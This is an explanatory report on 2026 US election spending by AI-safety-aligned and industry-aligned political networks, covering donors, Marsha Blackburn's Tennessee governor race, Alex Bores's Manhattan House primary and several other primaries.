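The Public First super PAC received most of the large gifts from named individuals, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. Three of Anthropic's technical staff gave to it in June: Peter Lofgren gave $999,900, Shauna Kravec $500,000 and Nicholas Joseph $250,000. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave it $400,000, plus $100,000 to each of the other two super PACs. Donors outside Anthropic included Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000, and Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind, who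 gave $250,000.

People at Anthropic gave the three super PACs about $3.4 million, more than three quarters of the money from named individuals. But the nonprofit gave them $24.3 million, roughly four fifths of what they raised from outside their own network. Anthropic had barred the use of its gifts in elections, so this money had to come from the nonprofit's other donors, whom it doesn't name. When Transformer made the same calculation in the spring, the sum was $5.5 million.

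Transformer called the arrangement ironic because the group's website listed "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. It noted that Leading the Future disclosed all the donors to its super PAC, although that network also funded Build American AI, a nonprofit with secret donors. Unlike Build American AI, Public First Action sent money from undisclosed donors to committees that bought election ads.

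Public First Action declined to discuss its donors as a general policy. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said the group was working "to elevate the American public's call for AI safeguards" and that its opponents were trying to buy the election. That does not answer the objection, since voters could want safeguards and still want to know who is paying for the ads. Cohen, who gave to a super PAC under his own name, defended the arrangement more directly, saying it "seems pretty standard".

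Cohen is right that the practice is common. The four main super PACs working for the two parties in House and Senate races took $197.7 million from allied groups with undisclosed donors between January 2025 and June 2026, according to Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026). But its prevalence is also an argument for changing the law. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calls for stronger disclosure rules to make it easier to "follow the money", and makes the same criticism of political money from OpenAI's and Anthropic's sides.

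Transformer conceded that openness about AI models, which helps the public judge dangerous technology, has a different purpose from openness about donations, which helps prevent corruption. A group can therefore support the first and avoid the second without contradicting itself. But a member of Congress may well know who paid for a campaign that helped them, even when voters do not.

Disclosure can also come too late to inform voters. Between 8 and 11 June, Leike, Lofgren, Joseph, Woolverton and Kravec gave the Public First super PAC $2.4 million. On 12 June it sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was then advertising for Bores. Public First filed the report naming the five donors on 15 July, three weeks after the primary.

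## Marsha Blackburn and the Tennessee governor's race

Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator running for governor of Tennessee, was one of the first two candidates the network advertised for. The FEC's records contain none of its spending on her because she was running for a state office. Blackburn had helped to defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, which made her seem an obvious choice for Public First Action, but she had also proposed a federal AI law to replace the states' differing rules with a single set.

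### The compromise Blackburn abandoned

Tennessee's music industry gave the state its own reason to worry about the moratorium. In March 2024 Governor Bill Lee signed the ELVIS Act, which added a person's voice to the name, photograph and likeness that state law already protected. Under the act, singers can sue over unauthorised AI imitations of their voices, including suing companies that distribute tools made mainly to produce them. In the US Senate, Blackburn co-sponsored the NO FAKES Act, a bill to create a similar right nationally.

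The five-year moratorium that Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed to on 29 June 2025 exempted state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices, and the use of a person's name, image or voice, but even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Almost any rule that binds AI developers burdens them to some degree, so companies could still have challenged the ELVIS Act in court.

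Child safety advocates objected, and Blackburn withdrew her support about a day later. She said the wording was not acceptable to the people who most needed protection and could let large technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in proposing to strike the moratorium from the bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it early on 1 July.

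Still, Blackburn had been willing to accept a five-year pause, and she did not reject preemption in principle even when she withdrew. She held that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal protections, such as an online privacy law and her own Kids Online Safety Act. That is close to Carson's view that preemption is acceptable if the federal law is strong enough.

Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022. It would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to children, including sexual exploitation and eating disorders. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Blackburn was still campaigning for it in May 2026, when she told a rally of bereaved parents that Americans were "not interested in toothless reforms", according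 to her office's *Blackburn Joins Parents Urging Congress to Pass Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). Her support for the bill shows that she was willing to regulate technology companies, but because it was written with social media in mind, it is little evidence of her views on the most powerful AI models.

### The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act

Blackburn's federal AI bill covers much more. She outlined it in December 2025, shortly after Trump's executive order against state AI laws, and published a full discussion draft in March 2026. The outline, described in her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), would require certain companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter. Data centre operators would have to pay the full cost of the energy and water infrastructure they need, with none passed on to other customers.

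In *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), published by Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network said the draft would strengthen the Department of Energy's ability to test the most advanced AI systems. The government would collect data on serious incidents, including cases where people lose control of an AI system. The draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, a permanent legal basis. Other supporters said it would impose a legal duty of care on developers and let state attorneys general and private individuals sue them for harm.

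The bill would override, or preempt, some state AI laws, but Blackburn's office didn't list them when it promoted the draft in April. She said that Congress should create "one rulebook for AI", and the bill's full name ends with "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry". Among her supporters, Mike Davis, who founded the conservative Article III Project, said this part of the bill would carry out Trump's policy to "end the 50-state patchwork", while the leaders of the Alliance for a Better Future, who wanted strong guardrails, said the bill handled preemption "with care and thoughtfulness".

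When Congress overrides state laws, it normally does so on the subjects its own law covers. The draft covers safety testing and incident reports for advanced models, as do Scott Wiener's SB 53 in California and Alex Bores's RAISE Act in New York, so those two laws look the most exposed. If Davis was right about the bill, it would also stop states from passing rules on algorithmic discrimination like those in Manny Rutinel's original Colorado act. The ELVIS Act may be safer. The draft also covers voice cloning, but the NO FAKES Act, as introduced in 2025, would have spared state laws already in force.

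Supporting this bill fit Public First Action's conditional position on preemption, since the bill's duty of care and private lawsuits go well beyond SB 53's requirements. Carson endorsed the draft in April as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling it "a rulebook that puts people first". But donors who wanted to protect SB 53 or the RAISE Act might not have expected the group to support a senator who wanted to replace them with a national law. There was also a risk that Republican leaders would keep the preemption and drop most of the safeguards in negotiations. Blackburn had briefly accepted a similar bargain in June 2025.

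### The advertising of February 2026

Public First Action launched its ads for Blackburn on 12 February, the day Anthropic announced its first $20 million for the group. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations* that the network began advertising for Pete Ricketts in Nebraska the same day. Public First Action, a nonprofit, paid for the Blackburn ads itself, while Defending Our Values PAC paid for the Ricketts ads and had to report them to the FEC.

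The group told Birnbaum that the ads would focus on Blackburn's work on children's online safety. In the first ad, it also praised her federal AI bill, a month before she published the full text. Rozen (2026), writing for Reuters, instead introduced her as a candidate who had opposed a ban on state AI laws. Her opposition to the ban was the stronger reason for the group to support her, but child safety was an easier message for Republican primary voters, and Blackburn later used it in her own ads.

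The group did not say how much it spent. Press reports described its purchases for both senators as six-figure sums, so Blackburn's cost between $100,000 and just under $1 million.

Outsiders also can't tell whose money paid for the ads. Anthropic's ban on using its donations in elections covered state races too, so if the ads were meant to help Blackburn become governor, other donors must have paid for them. If the group counted them as public education about a senator's work, it could in principle have used Anthropic's money.

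### Why the public records have a gap

When Defending Our Values PAC (2026) reported buying $148,575 of television advertising in July, it used a standard FEC form with boxes only for House, Senate and President. Blackburn, a sitting senator, had won re-election to a six-year term in 2024, so she was not a federal candidate in 2026.

In late July, a Tennessee man named Chip Buck complained to the state's Registry of Election Finance about another group, the American Exceptionalism Institute, a nonprofit that had been running ads against Blackburn since about 10 June. According to News From The States, Buck wrote that Tennessee requires a 501(c)(4) to report spending of at least $5,000 on material that names or shows a candidate within 60 days of a primary or general election. He estimated that the institute's ads had cost more than $463,000.

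The primary was on 6 August, so the 60 days began on 7 June. Public First Action had launched its ads in February, 175 days before the primary. If Buck described the rule correctly, the group had nothing to report unless it advertised on or after 7 June. The state's records are therefore unlikely to show what the February ads cost, and the lack of a report would not mean that the group had broken the law.

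Even at the top of the range, the ads were a small part of the money in the race. Blackburn had raised $12.83 million, and a supporting committee, Team Tennessee PAC, had raised another $3.2 million, according to TN Firefly's *Marsha Blackburn*. News From The States reported that the Tennessee Freedom Fund, registered to the president of the conservative Club for Growth, raised $4.6 million between April and June. The fund had spent more than $2 million on ads before the primary, according to the Nashville Banner.

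### The August primary

Blackburn began 2026 far ahead of her Republican rivals, Representative John Rose and state legislator Monty Fritts. In an April poll, she had 63 percent to Rose's 10. Her lead then shrank, and one poll in late July had her only four points ahead of Rose. She won the primary comfortably with 43.6 percent, or about 311,000 votes, according to TN Firefly's *Tennessee Governor Republican Primary* (2026). Rose had 32.9 percent and Fritts 23.5 percent. Tennessee has no runoff, so she didn't need a majority. She became the first woman the state's Republicans had nominated for governor, according to McCall's *Blackburn advances to general election, first woman to win party nomination* (2026).

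AI came up in the primary mainly because the American Exceptionalism Institute ran an attack ad in July with an AI-generated depiction of Blackburn. Governor Lee had signed a law in April requiring political ads to disclose such content, according to TN Firefly (2026), which also reported that Blackburn's team was considering a defamation suit. Comcast and Viamedia stopped running the ad, according to her campaign (*Sen. Blackburn fights AI-generated attack ad*, Axios, 2026). A broad moratorium on state AI rules might have blocked the disclosure law, but the dispute was about honesty in advertising, not how to regulate AI developers.

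Three of Blackburn's own television ads did not mention AI. In the first, published in her campaign's *Marsha Blackburn Releases First TV Ad in Race for Tennessee Governor* (2026), she promised to stop Chinese front companies from buying land. In another, described in her campaign's *Bell To Bell* (2026), she proposed banning mobile phones from classrooms and blamed "Big Tech" for distracting children. A third, whose script appears in the campaign's *Marsha Blackburn Releases Latest TV Ad in Race for Tennessee Governor* (2026), credited her with protecting children online.

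### Data centres in the general election

Data centres were a bigger issue than AI models in the general election. David Hatley, a businessman running as an independent, began a statewide television campaign on 21 August with an ad that complained of "data centers expanding, cameras watching us everywhere". *Tennessee gubernatorial candidate Hatley bashes data centers in campaign ad* (Rau, 2026) called the regulation of data centres a "hot-button issue" from Memphis to Knoxville.

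Blackburn wanted more computing in Tennessee but did not want households to pay for it. In September, she discussed the strain on the power grid and ways to protect electricity customers (Fox Business, *Democrats do not want to give GOP, Trump 'a win'*, 2026). The data centre clause in her bill was also meant to protect those customers. Three weeks later, she and Tennessee's other senator, Bill Hagerty, described how new nuclear power could make the state the country's centre of computing (Motycka, *Blackburn, Hagerty Court Nuclear Power for New Data Centers*, 2026). These positions are compatible if the operators really do pay, but Hatley was competing for voters who didn't want the data centres at all.

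Data centres were not the main subject of the contest between Blackburn and her Democratic opponent, the Memphis councillor Jerri Green. *Tennessee elects Blackburn as first female governor by thin margin* (Bacallao, 2026) reports that Blackburn refused to debate and concentrated on national issues such as China. Hatley attacked her for taking money from outside the state, while she and her supporters spent nearly $10 million attacking him over his past bank fraud convictions.

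### The result in November

Blackburn won with 957,136 votes (45.52 percent) to Green's 902,953 (42.95 percent), a lead of 54,183 votes, or just under 2.6 percentage points. Hatley received 195,564 votes (9.30 percent) and another independent, Lauren Pinkston, 26,200 (1.25 percent), according to The Duck 93.9 FM's *Bricken re-elected to state house; Blackburn wins TN Governor’s race* (2026). A Nashville television station put Blackburn's margin at 2.5 points and called it the closest in 130 years (Davis, 2026, *Tennessee elects first female governor*).

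These are complete counts from all 95 counties, but the Tennessee Secretary of State's *November 3, 2026 Election* (2026) labels them "Final Unofficial Results". *When Will Tennessee Certify the 2026 Midterm Election Results?* (Stout, 2026) reports that counties had until 23 November to certify their totals before state officials combined them. Certification could change the totals slightly, but a lead of 54,000 votes leaves little doubt about the winner.

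The result was much closer than the polls had suggested. The last poll before the election put Blackburn 19 points ahead, and Bill Lee had won by 32 points in 2022. Part of the drop in the Republican margin came from a national swing to the Democrats. Stout, who works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Tennessee, also said anger at the legislature's new congressional map had raised turnout, but the ACLU was not neutral on the map, having challenged it in court.

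Hatley's vote total was more than three times Blackburn's margin over Green, and many of his votes probably came from conservatives. Some of these voters may have cared about data centres, but Hatley also campaigned against surveillance cameras and Blackburn's donors, and it is impossible to tell how many votes each issue won him. Blackburn's win is even weaker evidence that voters approved of AI safeguards, because neither her own ads nor the main attacks on her were about them.

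### Blackburn as governor-elect

The day after the election, Blackburn promised to work with the legislature to lower the cost of living, which had not been a focus of her campaign (Bacallao, 2026, *Blackburn pivots to affordability after surviving blue wave as Tennessee governor-elect*). Davis reported that she also had plans for the state's roads. She does not appear to have spoken specifically about AI policy since winning. The issue will probably come up anyway, because the legislature may consider data centre bills next session and a state council on AI could help shape them (Davis, 2026, *Legislation impacting Data Center expansion could be a focus*).

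Her victory also means that Public First Action will lose an ally in the Senate, where she helped to stop the moratorium. She must leave the chamber to become governor, as the Associated Press noted in *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee* (2026). She plans to stay until her inauguration in January 2027 so that she can choose her own interim replacement, who may not share her interest in AI. Another senator would then have to take up her AI bill. As governor, though, Blackburn will be able to sign or veto state AI laws, and she'll have a new reason to object if Congress tries to override them.

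### Other candidates for state office

Byron Donalds, the Florida congressman running for governor, is the only other candidate for state office whom the network is known to have supported. Public First Action included him in its July advertising project, but those ads may have been about his work in Congress rather than his campaign for governor.

The group's February plans included other state races. No published list shows which other state candidates the network supported, if any. Chenoweth's August article on AI money in state elections gave a running total of $55.5 million, but that covered only federal races. Each state sets its own disclosure rules, so the group could have paid for more ads like Blackburn's without leaving a record in any national database.

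## Alex Bores in New York's 12th District

The Public First network spent more on Alex Bores's Democratic primary in Manhattan than on all its other federal races combined. Bores, a state assemblyman from the East Side, had sponsored New York's main AI safety law and was running for the House seat Jerry Nadler was leaving. Leading the Future had been advertising against him since December 2025. On 23 June 2026, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, an assemblyman from the Upper West Side who had co-sponsored the same law.

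The district is so Democratic that the winner of the primary was almost certain to go to Congress.

### Bores and Palantir

Bores was a computer engineer before he entered politics. From November 2014 to March 2019 he worked for Palantir, a data analysis company with large government contracts, and by the end he was helping to run its federal business (City & State, 2026). Palantir's customers include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations. Bores says he never worked on the ICE contract. He also says he quit over the company's work on immigration enforcement (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

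Bores's technical background made him a credible author of AI legislation, but his opponents could attack him for working at Palantir, which Democratic voters already disliked.

### What the RAISE Act requires

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its requirements apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires these companies to publish and follow a detailed framework for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk".

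The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only certain kinds of model behavior, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or escaping its developer's control. A company must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

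Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but only large developers face fines. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there were no results to judge at the time of the primary.

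The legislature had passed a much stronger bill in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred a company from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million. It would have covered companies based on their spending on training models, which would have included a developer with billions in venture capital and few sales.

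Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her counter-proposal copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). After a stalemate, Bores and his Senate co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, won back some of what she had cut. They kept the 72-hour deadline (California allows 15 days) and gained a new state office to oversee AI developers, but lost the ban on releasing dangerous models, the spending test and most of the fines.

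Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators had dropped an annual outside audit from the bill before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) mistakenly lists the audit among the provisions the amendments removed.

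The most important change was the loss of the ban. Under the final law, each company writes its own framework, so a company can make compliance easy by writing an undemanding one. Still, a published promise that the attorney general can enforce is stronger than a voluntary one, and Bores presented the deal as proof that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Leading the Future also supported the final version but kept advertising against Bores, presumably because it objected to what he had first tried to pass or to what he might try in Congress.

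### The spending from December to June

Leading the Future pledged $10 million to defeat Bores, according to *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a supporter's appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, spent nearly $120,000 on a first ad in December and $326,000 on a second in January. It had spent $1.1 million by 19 February, when Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that the Public First network was responding with $450,000.

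The network remained the smaller spender for the next few months. As of March, it had spent about $602,000 to Think Big's $1.95 million. Around the start of June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $3.01 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC and $4.17 million from Think Big. The network's final total was about $15 million, most of it spent in the last two weeks, compared with just over $8.1 million from Leading the Future.

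From 15 to 18 June, Jobs and Democracy PAC reported about $3.6 million in television, online, newspaper and digital billboard ads for Bores, according to Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*. Six of the payments are for exactly $294,142 and five for exactly $114,285. These may be instalments, or the committee may have entered some payments more than once. If every repeat were an error, the total would fall by about $1.9 million, but the network would still have spent far more than Think Big.

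That late surge was probably poor value, since by mid-June anyone likely to vote had already seen a great deal of advertising about Bores.

### Allied groups and the rest of the money

Press reports often attributed all of AI safety groups' spending on Bores to Anthropic or its allies. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) put that spending at $19 million. About $15 million of it came from the Public First network and about $4 million from other groups.

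The largest of these seems to have been You Can Push Back, which had spent $1.9 million by early June. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) described it as aligned with the cryptocurrency industry and listed it separately from the Anthropic-backed committee. It is probably the super PAC through which Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, supported Bores. Brown and colleagues reported that Larsen had pledged $3.5 million. Another group, Dream NYC, had spent $581,549 by early June. Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organisers founded with support from technology workers, reported $285,000 on 18 June.

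In early June, the allies accounted for 45 percent of the AI safety side's spending on Bores, a larger share than they ended with. That side was already outspending Think Big, but only because of the allies' spending.

Outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race, the most in any House primary of the 2026 cycle, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Of that, the two AI camps spent about $27 million, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put in $10 million for Lasher.

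The two leading candidates, Bores and Lasher, had roughly equal outside help. Bores had $19 million in support, while Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against him. Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher brought the total opposing Bores to about $18 million.

### What the advertisements said

Think Big attacked Bores over immigration. In a January ad, the group said he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE", according to City & State (2026). Bores's campaign sent a letter calling the ad false and defamatory and demanding that the group stop, but it did not.

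The ad had some basis, since Bores helped lead Palantir's federal business while the company held an ICE contract. But that does not mean he built or sold what ICE bought, and he denies working on the contract. The attack was also odd coming from this group, because Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir. The appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum called Think Big "a PAC sponsored by Palantir", but the donor was Lonsdale, not the company.

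According to the same appeal, the attack ads left out AI safety because Leading the Future's position on it was so unpopular. This explanation is partisan but plausible. In a March NBC News poll, 57 percent of voters said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and an ad accusing Bores of regulating AI companies might well have won him votes in a Democratic primary.

The network's FEC filings don't show whether it spent its $15 million on telling voters about the RAISE Act, answering the charge about Palantir, or something else, such as Bores's opposition to Trump. This limits what anyone can conclude about AI as an issue from the votes he received.

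### The rival polls of March 2026

In March both networks gave the news site Transformer polls of the race, and each poll favored the side that paid for it. The figures below come from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, which also reported a poll for George Conway, a candidate, lawyer and critic of Trump. Jack Schlossberg is a grandson of President John F. Kennedy.

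| Candidate | Public First Action's poll | Leading the Future's poll | Conway campaign's poll | Result in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 19% | 6% | Not reported | 39% |
| Alex Bores | 20% | 11% | 11% | 35% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 18% | 23% | 25% | 11% |
| George Conway | 13% | 13% | Not reported | 6% |

The two networks' polls differed by nine points on Bores and thirteen on Lasher. Transformer gave no sample sizes or question wording for either poll, so readers could not work out the margins of error. But if each pollster had interviewed 500 people, a common number for a House district, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than four or five points, so the pollsters must have done something differently.

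The two pollsters may have handled undecided voters differently. The four candidates' shares add up to 70 percent in Public First Action's poll and only 53 percent in Leading the Future's. A pollster who presses people to name a favourite will get higher figures for most candidates. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because Schlossberg did worse in the poll with fewer undecided voters. The pollsters probably also made different assumptions about who would vote, which is hard to predict in a primary.

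A group with a stake in the race can mislead people with real poll numbers. It can commission several polls and release only the most favourable, ask about a candidate's achievements before asking how people will vote, or define likely voters in a way that favours its candidate. Both networks had reason to do this. Leading the Future wanted donors and politicians to believe that the attacks had worked, while Public First Action wanted them to believe that the attacks had failed. Brad Carson said that after nearly $2 million in attacks "the result is that he's leading the primary".

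The Conway campaign's poll gives some support to Leading the Future's figure for Bores. That campaign had no part in the fight over AI, though it had its own reasons for choosing which numbers to share. But Leading the Future's poll put Lasher fourth when he was already the clear favourite in prediction markets. An Emerson College poll on 21 May had Bores and Lasher level, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev. Emerson was not working for either network, so its poll is better evidence, but it doesn't establish which of the March polls was right.

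### The result

Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent. Schlossberg had 11 percent, the late-rising Nina Schwalbe 7 percent and Conway 6 percent, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Lasher led Bores by 4,284 votes, 40,106 to 35,822, with nearly all the votes counted on election night (Saltonstall and Seltz, *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race*, 2026). The network spent about $420 for each vote Bores received in that count.

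### Explanations for the result

Bores would have won if about 2,150 of Lasher's voters, or 2 percent of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead. Six months of attack ads could easily have changed that many votes. Think Big also reached voters first, on a subject that many Manhattan Democrats cared about more than AI.

Leading the Future did not claim the victory, however. When Axios asked about Bores's defeat for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the defeat. That reads a lot into a bland statement, and Leading the Future may have seen little to celebrate in Lasher's win.

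Calvin thought the attacks had helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". The attacks made Bores nationally known as the politician the AI industry wanted to stop, which must have helped him raise money. By early June, Anthropic employees had given his campaign $186,000 and OpenAI employees had given $57,500, even though OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the ads against him.

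But Bores's support grew while the network and its allies were spending $19 million on him, and most candidates in an open race become better known as the vote approaches. His rise could have come from the backlash, the advertising or an ordinary campaign going well, and the polls cannot separate these causes. Even if Calvin is right about the early months, the later attacks may have lost Bores votes he needed at the end.

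Lasher's local support is a simpler explanation. Nadler had chosen him as his successor. Lasher was also endorsed by Hochul, who had once employed him and had rewritten Bores's bill, while Mayor Zohran Mamdani stayed out of the race. Lasher campaigned on his long experience in Democratic politics and on housing and affordability, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Prediction markets had made him the favourite in March, before either AI network had spent most of its money, which suggests that his advantages were mainly local. His win was still not certain, since Emerson found the race level in May. But Nadler's endorsement and Bloomberg's $10 million are probably enough to explain a four-point win without any help from Think Big.

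The choice between the two men mattered less for AI policy than the spending suggested. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan noted, and he supported a moratorium on building data centres. New York State Assembly's *A06453* lists him as the first co-sponsor of the RAISE Act, but 16 other members also co-sponsored it, so this is weaker evidence of commitment than writing the bill and negotiating it with the governor. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children. He was speaking loosely, because Anthropic had barred the use of its gifts in elections, and Leading the Future's main link to OpenAI was OpenAI's president, who gave his own money.

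Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that the Public First network had wanted to be able to say it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". The network spent heavily but failed, and Leading the Future succeeded in keeping Bores, whom it had singled out, from winning the seat. But the Public First network can probably count on the vote of the winner, Lasher, for much of what Bores would have supported, since Lasher co-sponsored Bores's bill.

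## Results in the other congressional primaries

By early July 2026, Bores was the only candidate backed by the Public First network who had lost a primary, according to CNBC's count. Among the winners, Valerie Foushee, a sitting congresswoman, narrowly beat a challenger who campaigned against AI money. Celeste Maloy won by almost two to one, and Colin Allred defeated an incumbent from his own party.

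### Valerie Foushee in North Carolina's 4th District

Foushee beat Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner, in the Democratic primary on 3 March, and Allam conceded the next day. The district is solidly Democratic, so the primary effectively decided the seat. Williams Mullen (2026), a law firm, described the race as a contest between traditional party interests and a younger, more progressive part of the party.

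Outside groups spent more than $3.8 million on Nida Allam and Valerie Foushee's first contest in 2022, making it the most expensive primary in the state's history, and the 2026 race was on course to pass that, according to Michigan Public's *Nida Allam concedes to Valerie Foushee in closely-watched primary* (2026). In 2022 they argued about the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group, which put $433,000 into Foushee's campaign. Foushee pledged before the 2026 race not to take AIPAC's money, but Allam kept attacking her over it. On immigration, Allam wanted to abolish ICE, while Foushee wanted to defund it and reform the wider system.

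Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's Democratic arm, began spending for Foushee less than two weeks before the vote. Transformer's log shows $1.6 million in payments between 19 and 23 February, including $1 million on 23 February. That total was more than 40 percent of what all outside groups combined had spent in the record-breaking 2022 race.

Allam quickly made the money an issue, criticising Foushee's corporate AI backers in late February at an event she held against a proposed AI data centre in the town of Apex. She said they were "so concerned with cleaning up their image" that they had got involved in the race, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*. Foushee did not support the Apex project either, but she thought local leaders should decide. She wanted Congress to set national standards for the effects of data centres on local environments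 and infrastructure. Allam supported Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a national moratorium on building data centres.

In her concession statement, Allam accused the AI lobby of buying its first seat in Congress, according to NBC News Clone's *Rep. Valerie Foushee defeats progressive challenger Nida Allam in North Carolina primary*. "AI lobby" is misleading for a group that wanted stricter rules than most of the industry. Still, Allam had good reason to connect the ads with Anthropic. The company had announced its $20 million gift only a week before the first payment for Foushee, and disclosed the ban on using the money in federal elections only after the vote.

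The dispute also had little to do with the network's own programme, such as testing powerful models and publishing safety plans. Voters heard a good deal about AI, but mainly about data centres and political money. The network helped the candidate who was less restrictive on data centres, so a voter who wanted strong rules for AI developers and no new data centre nearby had no obvious choice.

### The Texas runoffs

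In Texas, the top two candidates go to a runoff if nobody wins more than half of the primary vote. All three Texans the network supported competed in runoffs on 26 May and won.

Colin Allred, a former Dallas congressman, was running in the 33rd District against Julie Johnson, the Democrat who had succeeded him in the House. He was the only one of the network's five Democrats to challenge an incumbent. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), Allred's priorities included export controls on chips and a federal AI framework that left state laws in place, both close to the group's positions. Voters could ask about his priorities through a chatbot, presented as his six-month-old puppy, that ran on Anthropic's Claude and was available on his website.

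Johnson had also called on Congress to regulate AI, but she objected to the puppy, which she said had spread misinformation about Allred's record and endorsements. She said using it raised "serious concerns" about how he would approach AI in Congress.

Carlos De La Cruz trailed John Lujan by 27.1 percent to 32.5 percent in the 3 March Republican primary for the 35th District, a redrawn seat around San Antonio, according to Ballotpedia. President Trump had endorsed De La Cruz, while Governor Greg Abbott had endorsed Lujan. Defending Our Values PAC, the network's Republican arm, spent almost $480,000 on De La Cruz before the first round and about $1 million more before the runoff. He won the runoff by 57.6 percent to 42.4 percent, according to NBC News Clone's *Texas House District 35 Primary Runoff Results 2026* (2026). Cryptocurrency groups also advertised for him, and their spending and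 the AI money together came to more than $2 million, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

De La Cruz had never held office, but on his campaign website he called for stronger export controls on chips and better security at AI labs, and supported AI and cryptocurrency development. These positions satisfy half of Carson's test from January. The website does not say whether developers should have to meet any requirements before releasing a model.

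The support for Alex Mealer, running in the 9th District in east Harris County, is harder to explain. In a statement to The Texas Tribune, published on 1 April, she said that she wanted uniform national regulation with safeguards and room for innovation, and that she looked forward to helping "codify this guidance into law". She meant Trump's legislative framework for AI, which urged Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to set a "minimally burdensome national standard". Public First Action existed largely to prevent that kind of preemption. Yet Defending Our Values PAC, which had spent about $234,000 on Mealer by mid-March, spent about $670,000 more after the statement appeared. It also spent $98,000 against her runoff opponent, the state legislator Briscoe Cain.

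Perhaps Mealer had been more specific in private, or the group considered Cain worse. It may have decided that a new member who owed it something would be open to persuasion on the details. But backing Mealer fits what the group said about state laws less well than any of the network's other primary choices.

### The primaries of May and June

Brian Poindexter, an ironworker, won the Democratic nomination in Ohio's 7th District on 5 May, and Bob Brooks, a firefighter and union leader, won the party's nomination in Pennsylvania's 7th on 19 May. Republicans held both seats. Jobs and Democracy PAC reported its main purchase for Poindexter only 11 days before the Ohio vote.

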